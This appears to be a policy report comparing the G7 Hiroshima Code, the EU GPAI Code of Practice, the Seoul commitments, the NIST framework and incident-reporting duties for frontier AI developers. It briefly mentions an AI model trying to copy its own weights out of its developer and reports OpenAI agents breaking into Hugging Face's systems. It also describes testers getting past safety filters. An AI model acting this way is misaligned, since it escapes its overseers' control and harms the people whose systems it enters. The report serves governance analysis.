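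After release, the EU Code requires the provider to give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to a counterpart with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, for example on user data and responsible disclosure. It also may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days unless an exceptional reason requires it. Action 2 of the Hiroshima Code encourages companies to help outsiders find and report flaws, but it does not give researchers a right to publish.

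### What a company writes down, and who reads it

The public transparency report under action 3 is separate from a Hiroshima report. The transparency report should cover, for example, the company's safety evaluations, the system's important limitations, its risks to society and the results of red-teaming. It should be clear enough for deployers and users to interpret the system's output.

The EU Code divides similar information among several documents:

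| Document | Main readers | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima transparency report | The public | For each significant new release |
| EU model documentation | Companies that build on the model; the AI Office and national authorities on request | Ready when the model enters the EU market |
| EU Safety and Security Model Report | The AI Office | By the time the model enters the EU market, with later updates |
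| Published summary of the Model Report | The public | If necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |

The Model Documentation Form marks who may receive each item. For training compute, for example, the AI Office can ask for the figure to two significant digits and national authorities can ask for its order of magnitude, but companies that build on the model receive neither. Those companies do receive details such as the model's intended uses and the software it requires. If they need more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the provider should normally answer within 14 days. The provider must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release.

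The Safety and Security Model Report is much more detailed, and only providers of models with systemic risk have to write it. The provider must justify its decision to release the model and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report must include all evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also describes how the provider plans to develop the model over the next six months, which few companies would want competitors to read.

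The provider may redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it. If the AI Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. The provider must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with exceptions such as a model that has not changed.

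The EU Code asks companies to publish less than the Hiroshima Code does. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and similarly safe models are exempt. The European Commission only encourages signatories to consider publishing their model documentation. The AI Act separately requires a public summary of training content, but that summary does not cover how a model performed in safety tests. A company could therefore satisfy the AI Office and still publish less than the G7 expects.

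### How secure the model must be

Under action 6, companies should store model weights in a suitably secure environment with limited access, manage vulnerabilities and review their defences regularly. Protection should fit the circumstances and the risks, but the G7 does not say which kinds of attackers the defences should be able to stop.

EU signatories must do this in a Security Goal, a statement of the attackers their measures are meant to withstand. The goal must include insiders and a defined kind of outside group:

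- about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals
- several months of work and a budget of up to €1 million for the operation
- substantial existing infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no existing access to the company

Government hackers fall outside this description. A provider has to include them only if they are among the "other expected threat actors" for its model, which leaves it some discretion. The term "insider" covers disloyal staff and also an AI model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company, a danger that the G7 does not mention under action 6.

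The appendix on security then lists specific measures, including a register of every device that holds the weights, encryption with at least 256-bit security, and background checks on people who could gain access. Providers must also review who has access at least every six months. A provider may replace most of the listed measures with others that achieve the same objective, but it must justify the change in its Model Report.

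The EU Code requires less than the Hiroshima Code in exempting providers from its security commitment for any model less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for dangerous capabilities, because a thief would gain little beyond what is already freely available. The Hiroshima Code has no such exemption, although a company could argue that lighter security fits the lower risk.

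### What only the Hiroshima Code includes

In Action 8, which contains some of the G7's firmest wording, organisations "commit" to conduct, support and invest in research on safety, security and trustworthiness, with priorities such as protecting children and avoiding harmful bias. The EU Code doesn't require a research budget or programme. Its preamble recognises that better safety methods are needed, and signatories must keep their own tests up to the state of the art, but they could do so using only methods that others developed.

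Action 9 of the Hiroshima Code calls on organisations to prioritise AI for the world's greatest challenges and to support digital literacy. The EU Code has no provision on either, because its drafters had the narrower task of helping providers show compliance with Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. Those articles regulate how companies document their models and manage risks, not which problems they work on.

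The two codes overlap slightly on technical standards. Action 10 of the Hiroshima Code encourages organisations to contribute to international standards on subjects such as testing, cybersecurity and watermarking. The EU Code encourages signatories to help develop standards for copyright opt-outs and to follow established standards when they manage their documentation. It also accepts that providers may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects as its Safety and Security chapter.

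The Hiroshima Code also covers privacy policies and the protection of personal data. The EU Code mentions privacy as a possible systemic risk, and its documentation form has a question on detecting unlawfully processed personal data. The EU Code has no general privacy commitment, since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already governs personal data.

### What only the EU Code includes

The G7 covers copyright in a single sentence of encouragement, while the EU Code has a whole chapter on it. EU law allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content, unless the copyright holder has reserved that right. Signatories must write a single policy document that explains how they respect these opt-outs and other copyright rules, and they must assign staff to carry it out. In practice they commit to:

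- use web crawlers (programs that collect web pages) that obey robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers what they may access
- respect other widely accepted machine-readable opt-outs
- leave paywalls intact and avoid websites that EU courts or authorities recognise as persistent large-scale infringers
- take proportionate technical steps to stop models from reproducing protected training content unlawfully
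- prohibit infringing uses in their terms, or warn users against them if the model is open source

Providers must also give copyright holders a contact point and a way to complain. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they must treat complaints fairly and answer in good time, unless a complaint is plainly groundless or repetitive.

The commitments on opt-outs apply to crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run for it. If a signatory buys a dataset that someone else scraped independently, the robots.txt commitment does not apply, but general copyright law still does. Following the chapter also does not prove that a company has complied with copyright law, which is for the courts to decide.

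The EU Code is more specific about responsibility for risk as well. Action 5 calls for accountability processes and staff training, but it leaves the organisation to decide who does what. EU signatories must allocate four responsibilities, and a large provider can meet this requirement with the following arrangement:

- **Oversight:** a board committee or an independent body supervises how the company manages risk.
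- **Ownership:** the executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates.
- **Support and monitoring:** another executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps to assess the risks and must not also run research or products.
- **Assurance:** an audit function checks whether the system works and reports to the board or a similar body.

This separation makes it harder for an executive who is under pressure to launch a product to also control the safety assessment. The provider must also give enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies the allocation of responsibilities as the part of this commitment that most needs clarification, and provides a detailed checklist. The report also notes that the rules reflect practice in other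 safety-critical industries.

The EU Code offers only limited protection for whistleblowers, and the Hiroshima Code has none. Signatories to the EU Code must promote a "healthy risk culture", and the Code gives seven examples of what indicates one. These include telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against anyone who gives authorities information about systemic risks in good faith. But a provider could try to show a healthy culture in other ways. Soder and Prović point out that earlier drafts had whistleblower provisions, and that the EU directive cited in the final text probably does not protect employees in the United States. Many of the largest providers have most of their staff there.

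### Do any of the provisions conflict?

In most of these cases, a company can satisfy both codes by meeting the stricter one. If the codes do conflict, it is most likely in their rules on disclosure and copyright.

The G7 wants companies to publish information about their models, while much of what EU signatories write is confidential. But the EU's confidentiality rules bind those who receive the information, such as the AI Office, and do not stop a provider from publishing its own test results. The G7 does not expect companies to reveal everything either. Under action 4, reporting should safeguard intellectual property, and the OECD tells organisations to keep confidential or proprietary data out of their Hiroshima reports.

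The hardest case is a result that would inform the public but also help attackers. Suppose testers find a series of prompts that gets a model to explain a step in making a pathogen. Action 3 lists red-teaming results among the contents of a transparency report. The company can publish that testers found a serious weakness and how it responded, but give the exact prompts only to the AI Office. The EU Code allows this kind of omission in published summaries, and the G7 asks only for "meaningful information". The company can therefore comply with both codes, but it has to prepare a public and a confidential version.

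Copyright is a simpler case, because the EU rule is stricter. A company might consider a filter against copied output an "appropriate" safeguard under action 11 and still train on works whose owners had opted out, which would break its EU commitment. The two rules don't conflict, because action 11 doesn't require training on those works. Countries that permit such training don't usually require it either, so a developer can respect the opt-outs there too.

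In action 11, the G7 also encourages companies to manage their training data in ways that reduce harmful bias. This is in some tension with respecting opt-outs, which can make the data less balanced. If most newspapers in a small language block AI crawlers, a model may have to learn that language largely from online forums. The developer can comply with both codes by buying licences or collecting other material, though this costs money.

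## What do the Seoul commitments add to the Hiroshima Code?

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to state in advance how much risk would be too much, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. They also promised to publish, by February 2025, a safety framework explaining how they would do this. The Hiroshima Code has no risk thresholds, no specific promise to stop and no deadline, but it covers more subjects, including privacy and copyright. Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a framework by March 2025. Several of the largest signatories have since weakened their promise to stop.

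The UK government's press release on the Seoul commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists the Hiroshima Code among the earlier agreements that the commitments build on.

### The eight commitments

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has eight commitments under three outcomes:

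| Outcome | Commitment | Closest part of the Hiroshima Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies identify, assess and manage risks | I. Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release | Action 1 |
| | II. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and monitor how close a model is to them | None |
| | III. Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | Actions 1 and 6, but without thresholds |
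| | IV. Set out what happens if a model reaches a threshold; in the extreme, do not develop or deploy it | A general sentence against systems that pose substantial risks |
| | V. Keep investing in better risk assessment and safeguards | Actions 8 and 10 |
| 2. Companies are accountable | VI. Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | Action 5 |
| 3. Companies are transparent | VII. Publish how they carry out I–VI, and share further details with trusted bodies | Actions 3, 4 and 5 |
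| | VIII. Explain how outsiders help to assess the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it | None, though action 1 includes external testing |

A company that already follows the Hiroshima Code would have to do the most new work to meet Commitments II and IV. Commitment VIII requires companies to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", so a company can meet it by stating that no outsider checks its work.

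### Thresholds and the promise to halt

Signatories may define a threshold by what a model can do, an estimate of the risk, the safeguards in place or how people will use the model. It should be possible to tell whether a model has breached the threshold. Signatories should explain how they chose it and give specific examples of intolerable situations. Governments and other trusted actors should give input "as appropriate".

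A company may release a model with a dangerous capability if safeguards keep the risk below the threshold, because the commitments treat a risk as intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". The company first adds safeguards and then assesses the remaining risk. It has to stop only if no available safeguard can bring that risk below the threshold.

The Hiroshima Code includes no such procedure for its sentence against "substantial risks." Publishing a Seoul framework would largely fulfill action 5, on disclosing risk management policies, but so would publishing a policy without thresholds.

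As under the EU Code, each company sets its own thresholds and can change them, even shortly before its next model would cross one. This flexibility is useful while testing methods are still developing. The Seoul signatories promised to publish their reasons when their methods change, but they do not have to send the new version to a regulator.

### An example: help with biological weapons

Suppose a company sets a threshold at the ability to help people without scientific training produce a known pathogen. In tests before release, novices using its new model complete many more of the necessary steps than novices with only a search engine. The company concludes that the model has reached the threshold and adds filters to block dangerous requests. Its framework allows release only if skilled testers get past the filters in fewer than 1% of attempts, but they succeed in 4%.

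| Stage | Hiroshima Code | Seoul commitments | EU Code, for a model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | Consider biological risks "as appropriate" | Publish a threshold, with reasons and examples | Define measurable risk tiers and send them to the AI Office |
| The model reaches the threshold | Apply appropriate safeguards | Follow the process in the framework | Add safeguards and assess the remaining risk, with a safety margin |
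| Testers succeed in 4% of attempts | The company judges whether this is good enough | No release until the rate is below 1% | No release until the risk meets the provider's acceptance criteria |
| No safeguard works | Avoid "substantial risks", as the company understands them | Do not develop or deploy the model | Restrict or withhold the model |
| The company releases it anyway | No penalty | No penalty, but a broken public promise | Possible fine under the AI Act |

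The promise to halt includes development because a model can be dangerous before release. For instance, thieves could steal an unreleased model's weights if the company could not protect them. Signatories of the EU Code similarly base decisions about development, release and use on whether the systemic risks are acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

Something close to the first part of this example happened in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies then released the models. These cases are evidence that thresholds can change what a company does, but they don't show whether a company would withhold a model.

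### What the Hiroshima Code covers and the Seoul commitments leave out

The Seoul text does not mention privacy, personal data, copyright or the quality of training data. Only its preamble, where the companies affirm a list of "current best practices", mentions tools for recognising AI-generated audio and images, research on societal risks, and the use of AI for the world's greatest challenges. In commitment VII, the companies promised public transparency only on commitments I to VI, so they did not promise to report on these three practices. The Hiroshima Code has a separate action for each of the three, and the OECD questionnaire includes questions about them.

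The Hiroshima Code is also more specific about which dangers to consider. The G7 listed seven groups of risk, while the Seoul signatories referred only to "severe risks" and left each company to decide what these are. Most chose similar ones. According to Bengio and colleagues, eleven of the twelve published frameworks cover biological threats. The exception is Cohere's, which focuses on misuse such as malware and on harm in ordinary use, such as discriminatory output.

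### How many companies published a framework

Four more companies had joined the original sixteen by March 2025, when METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks. One of the twelve, xAI's, was still a draft. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of what each signatory has published, divides the twenty as follows:

- **Published a framework (12):** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI
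- **Published something related (2):** IBM summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices
- **Published no framework (6):** 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI

Of the original sixteen signatories, ten kept the promise in full. The missing frameworks include those of all three Chinese signatories.

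The number has hardly changed since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine leading developers on evidence up to June 2026. It still found no published framework at Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Mistral has signed the EU Code, so if it provides a model with systemic risk, it should have given the AI Office a framework that the public cannot read.

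### What reviewers found in the frameworks

The most detailed review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The reviewers acknowledge that the benchmark is demanding for such a young field. But a company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its competitors would score just over 50%, so most could improve a great deal by using provisions that others have already written.

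Vague thresholds were one of the main problems. Many companies set theirs at "meaningful uplift", or meaningful help to an attacker, without defining "meaningful". Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds, and none had published a figure for its safeguards like the 1% in the example above. OpenAI came closest to a measurable threshold in one area, AI that improves itself, where the threshold is a model that can produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. Under the Seoul text, outsiders should be able to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they rarely can when the threshold has no such measure.

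The promise to halt was also weak in most frameworks. No company scored above 50% on this criterion, and eight scored 25% or less. xAI, for example, wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system under certain conditions.

Some frameworks became weaker when companies revised them:

- **xAI** included specific capability thresholds in its draft of February 2025 and removed them from the final version that August. Its Grok 4 model, released in between, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.
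- **Google DeepMind** replaced a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, "e.g. 2x" the pace of 2020–2024, with "substantially accelerating from historical rates".
- **Anthropic** removed its promise to pause on its own, whatever competitors do, from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026.

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the first two changes, which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to give reasons publicly. Anthropic did publish a long explanation, so it kept the promise of transparency while weakening the more important promise to stop. METR's *Published company policies* shows four revisions of Anthropic's policy since then, up to version 3.4. In July 2026, after at least three of these revisions, the Future of Life Institute was still calling on the company to restore its commitment to pause.

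According to the same index, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, as Anthropic has, and some companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The argument for such a condition is that a careful company that paused alone would lose ground to less careful ones, and the world would be no safer. One objection is that standards can fall across the industry. If one company releases a model with poor safeguards, a second can relax its own by arguing that its model adds little extra risk, and a third can then do the same.

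Commitment IV makes no exception for competitors' actions. A company could still claim to keep it by setting a threshold that counts only the risk it adds to what others have already created. Stelling and colleagues found clauses at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that measure risk against other available models or allow for competitors' weaker safeguards.

These reviews mostly assess what companies have written, and what they do may be better or worse. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's abilities and tests), although it had committed to sharing its test results. Bengio and colleagues note that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks are still limited, partly because there are no standardised audits.

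### How safety frameworks became an EU duty

Safety frameworks began as a company practice. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, a month before the G7 agreed on the Hiroshima Code. The Seoul commitments turned the practice into a shared promise, and the EU Code then made it a requirement for signatories whose models pose systemic risk. The EU Code also specifies much of the content. For example, Amazon's framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but the EU Code requires Amazon to assess harmful manipulation as well.

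*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, looked for precedents for the EU Code in the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and model cards. For most of the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft, it found relevant passages from at least five companies.

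This makes it harder to argue that the EU invented its safety rules without regard to industry practice. But five companies can be fewer than half of those in the study, and a relevant passage may describe a much weaker measure than the one in the draft. Stelling and colleagues say that their comparison does not indicate legal compliance. The comparison also uses the third draft of the EU Code, although it appeared on 11 July 2025, one day after the final version. The third draft had sixteen commitments on safety and security, and the final version has ten. To apply the result to the final version, someone would have to match the passages to its measures again and check them against newer versions of the companies' frameworks.

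California has gone further than the EU on publication. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, while the EU Code requires them to send theirs to the AI Office. A developer that violates its own framework under SB 53 faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make vaguer ones, since they are less likely to violate a framework that uses "may" instead of "will". The EU Code leaves less room for this because it sets minimum requirements for a framework's contents.

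## How does the NIST framework fit with the Hiroshima Code and the EU Code?

The NIST framework is a method for managing AI risks. A company that has applied it thoroughly will have much of the material for a Hiroshima report. It will have less of what the EU Code requires, because NIST set no minimum level of safety and lets each organisation choose which parts to use. The closest official comparison with the G7's work is an indirect one from 2024, which matches the framework to Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. Those guidelines incorporate the Hiroshima principles. Japan has since updated them, and NIST is revising the framework.

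### Four functions and 72 subcategories

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the four functions into 72 subcategories, each a short statement of something an organisation has done or put in place.

| Function | What the organisation does | Subcategories | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, responsibilities and a risk culture | 19 | 2.1: Staff know who is responsible for which risks |
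| Map | Works out what a system is for and whom it could harm | 18 | 1.5: The organisation has set and recorded its risk tolerance |
| Measure | Tests and monitors the system | 22 | 2.7: It has evaluated the system's security and resilience |
| Manage | Decides which risks come first and acts on them | 13 | 2.4: It can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways |

Suppose a company sells an AI coding assistant. Under the framework's govern function, it names the executive who is responsible for the product's risks. Under map, it lists possible harms, such as code with security flaws. Under measure, it finds that 3% of the assistant's answers contain a serious flaw. Under manage, it decides whether to retrain the model, add a scanner or accept the risk. NIST sets no limit on the share of flawed answers, so the company compares the 3% with a tolerance it chose itself.

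NIST explains that its Govern function applies to the whole organisation, while the other functions can apply to a single system. A company can therefore use the same governance documents for every model, but it can use test results only for the system they came from. NIST's Measure 2.3 is about performance in conditions similar to deployment, when filters are normally on. Those results may not be enough for the EU Code, which also requires tests of a version with few safeguards where appropriate.

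### Why it is a different kind of document

The NIST framework is voluntary, and organisations may apply only some of its 72 subcategories, which NIST calls outcomes. A company that has applied all 72 and one that has applied ten could both truthfully say they use the framework. The Hiroshima Code is also voluntary, but a company that endorses it takes on eleven specified actions. A signatory of the EU Code commits to particular documents, tests and deadlines.

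Measure 2.6 is the part of the NIST framework closest to a safety requirement. It calls for a company to demonstrate that a system is safe to deploy and that the remaining risk is within the company's tolerance. EU signatories also set their own risk tolerance, but they have to justify it to the AI Office. A company that uses the NIST framework can write that it tolerates "moderate" risk without further explanation.

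This looseness has a purpose, since a threshold for help with biological weapons would be useless to a bank that scores loan applications.

### The profiles for generative and general-purpose AI

A profile adapts the framework to one technology or sector. The July 2024 supplement is a profile for generative AI. In April 2026, NIST published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework*.

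*NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* lists twelve risks in its generative AI profile and suggests actions for them. Several match dangers in the Hiroshima Code and the EU Code, such as information about weapons, harmful bias and threats to information integrity. Others, such as confabulation (a model confidently giving false answers) and obscene or degrading content, are more typical of everyday products.

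The profile's twelve risks do not include loss of control or models that copy themselves. A developer that tested only for those twelve could therefore have no results on loss of control, one of the four risks the EU Code specifies.

UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity has written separate profiles of the NIST framework for general-purpose AI and for AI agents, both with 2026 versions. These profiles are closer in scope to the Hiroshima Code and the EU Code than the original framework.

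### One policy under all three frameworks

Action 5 of the Hiroshima Code, on governance and risk management policies, is a good test of how much a company can reuse across frameworks. For a provider of a model with systemic risk, the table matches each part of such a policy to the NIST framework and the EU Code.

| Part of the policy | NIST subcategory | EU Code | Evidence that could serve all three |
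|---|---|---|---|
| How the company assesses and controls risks | Govern 1.4 | Commitment 1: safety framework | The written policy |
| How much risk it accepts | Map 1.5 | Commitments 1 and 4: risk tiers and acceptance criteria | A chapter on thresholds, with reasons |
| Who is responsible | Govern 2.1 and 2.3 | Commitment 8: four responsibilities | A chart of roles and reporting lines |
| When the company reviews the policy | Govern 1.5 | Commitment 1: updates to the safety framework | A schedule and a log of changes |
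| What it tells others | Govern 4.2 | Commitment 10: a public summary where necessary | The published version |
| Privacy | Measure 2.10 | No general commitment | None for the EU Code; a privacy policy serves the other two |

A written policy is weak evidence that a company is following any of the three frameworks. Action 5 of the Hiroshima Code includes applying the policy, and NIST's Govern 1 category covers practices that an organisation has implemented effectively. Minutes of a meeting at which executives delayed a release because of a test result would be stronger evidence, and the company could describe that decision in its Hiroshima report without publishing the minutes.

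Now suppose the policy says that the company will not release a model with "unacceptable" cyber risks, that the head of product decides what is unacceptable, and that the board reviews the policy every year. If the company publishes and follows it, it has done most of what action 5 involves and can point to several NIST subcategories. For the EU Code it would still lack:

- measurable tiers for each of the four specified risks
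- a justification of the risk it accepts, and a safety margin
- someone to support and monitor risk management who does not also run research or products
- an unredacted copy sent to the AI Office

The EU file alone would not cover action 5 either, since it can omit a privacy policy and stay mostly confidential.

NIST may eventually provide a common format for the public part. In July 2026 it released draft templates for public AI documentation and invited comments until 16 September.

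### The crosswalk with Japan's guidelines

NIST and Japan's AI Safety Institute produced two crosswalks in 2024 (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, from April, compares terminology by setting NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as reliability and robustness, beside Japan's guiding principles.

NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, from September, compares concepts and is more useful for finding gaps. It starts from 39 topics in NIST's Playbook, a companion guide with suggested actions. Each row lists the NIST subcategories for a topic, the sections of the guidelines that Japan identified as addressing it, and any notable similarities or differences. In 33 rows the entry is "No differences noted", which a footnote defines as no major conceptual differences, though smaller ones may exist.

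The other six rows contain these differences:

| Topic | Emphasis in the NIST framework | Emphasis in Japan's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | Red-teaming | None beyond the shared concern |
| Deployment | None beyond the shared concern | Incentives to report problems after deployment |
| Decommissioning | Mechanisms and responsibilities for a safe shutdown | Information for stakeholders after a service ends |
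| Diversity | Expertise from several disciplines | None beyond the shared concern |
| Drift (changes in performance over time) | Regular monitoring to detect and correct it | None beyond the shared concern |
| Pre-trained models | Monitoring, and controls on other companies' technology | Protection against poisoning (tampering with a model or its training data) |

These differences do not necessarily apply to the Hiroshima Code. Action 1 of the Code, for example, explicitly includes red-teaming. The row that treats red-teaming as NIST's addition cites only the Japanese appendices for AI providers and business users, not the material for developers.

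The crosswalk doesn't mention the Hiroshima Code, but readers can trace the connection through Part 2.D of the guidelines, which contains the Hiroshima principles in the same order as the Code's eleven actions. The table cites eight of the eleven principles, leaving out VI (security), IX (the world's greatest challenges) and X (technical standards). None of the table's 39 topics is about global challenges or developing standards, which explains two of the omissions. Security has a row, but Japan cited other sections for it.

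Some matches are also too broad to guide a company. The principle behind action 5 appears in the row on governance, next to all 19 govern subcategories, so a company has to work out for itself which of them concern publishing a policy, as in the example above.

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists other comparisons, including some with international standards, South Korea's guidebook for trustworthy AI and Singapore's AI Verify testing framework. None covers the Hiroshima Code itself or the EU Code. The only comparison with EU law dates from January 2023 and uses the proposed AI Act, not the final text. NIST staff check that submissions reflect the framework accurately, but a listing is not an endorsement and does not mean that the two documents fully cover each other's contents.

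### What the revision will change

The Japanese crosswalk compares an older version of Japan's guidelines with a NIST framework that is now being revised. According to CSIS (2025), Japan issued version 1.1 of its guidelines in March 2025, six months after the second crosswalk. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its framework. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for risk managers, reports that the four functions remain and that no new version had appeared by March 2026. In mid-2026 NIST still described the revised version as in progress.

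The planned deletions affect some rows of the crosswalk much more than others. Govern 3.1 calls for decisions by a diverse team, and the crosswalk matches it to several Japanese sections. If NIST deletes it, the crosswalk will cite a provision that no longer exists. The Hiroshima Code would not change, so a company would still have to consider disinformation and harmful bias under action 1, but with less guidance from NIST. Most of the policy example should remain, since roles, risk tolerance and periodic review have little to do with the Action Plan's list.

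The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use. NIST has adopted the change in new documents, such as a November draft on attacks against "SI systems" (NIST, 2026). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies still use the old term.

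A new name alone does not change a subcategory's contents. But superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, so readers abroad could wrongly conclude that NIST's new documents cover only such systems. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. If NIST adopted a narrower definition than its current one for AI, the scope column of a crosswalk would also need correcting.

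### Government access to new models

For developers of frontier models, the most consequential federal change of 2026 is outside the NIST framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, describes it as a de facto licensing system. It began with an executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to design a voluntary process:

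1. The government measures a model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together select the partners that receive early access.

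Because public release usually follows the partner phase, the total delay can exceed 30 days, according to a note by the law firm Fenwick, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Conner had argued in August that it should be called licensing anyway, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and a broad launch followed only after officials approved it in July.

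The order's statement on licensing limits only what that part of the order authorises, and export controls rest on other powers, so the statement does not refute this argument. But Conner infers OpenAI's motive partly from the timing, and the center, an advocacy think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The two cases are good evidence that the government can delay a release without a licensing law. They are too few to show when it will do so, and the administration has not published the framework it reportedly completed in early August.

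The order also reduces NIST's role in testing frontier models. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which evaluates these models. Lawfare notes that the order assigns the new review to security agencies rather than the civilian standards office that had run the government's evaluations. The lead agencies only consult NIST's director, along with other officials.

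A crosswalk that uses the NIST framework to represent the United States therefore omits the federal process most likely to delay a frontier model. Nobody can add an accurate row for that process while its terms are secret. A developer may also not be free to include results from the classified benchmark in a Hiroshima report or send them to the AI Office.

One of Conner's open questions is whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model under Article 92 of the AI Act. If the American terms prohibited that access, a provider that had accepted them could not comply with both sets of rules.

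## Who must be told when something goes wrong?

The EU's rules and several American state laws require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to an authority, sometimes within days. The Hiroshima Code and the Seoul commitments contain no comparable duty. But the mandatory rules cover only events that meet a legal definition, and most definitions require actual harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A California official later said that the event did not meet the state's reporting threshold, and lawyers still disagree about whether EU law required a report.

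### The duties side by side

| Framework | What counts as an incident | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Is the report public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code, actions 2 and 4 | No definition | Developers of advanced AI | Other developers, authorities, civil society, academia and the public | No deadline | Partly, at the developer's discretion |
| Hiroshima report | No single event; organisations describe how they handle incidents | Organisations that take part | OECD | No deadline after an incident | Yes |
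| Seoul commitments | No definition | Signatories | Trusted bodies, such as home governments | No deadline | Not the sensitive details |
| AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident", defined by harm | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No |
| EU Code, Commitment 9 | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Signatories with such models | The same authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | No |
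| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No, but the state publishes anonymised summaries from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same definition as in California | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The office is to report annually |

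The G7 encourages developers to document incidents and share information about them "as appropriate". The OECD questionnaire covers how companies do this. Version 1 asked, for instance, how an organisation records its response to incidents and whether it reports them publicly. Version 2.0 still covers incident management, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. A company can describe its procedures in the questionnaire without mentioning any actual incidents.

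The Seoul signatories affirmed "information sharing" as a best practice and promised to give trusted bodies further details of their safety practices, but neither statement requires them to notify anyone of a particular event.

Article 55 leaves open how many days "without undue delay" means. The EU Code gives numbers, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full:

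| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

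The deadline runs from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start the clock. The provider has longer to report a death than a cyberattack, probably because an attack may still be spreading and authorities can help contain it.

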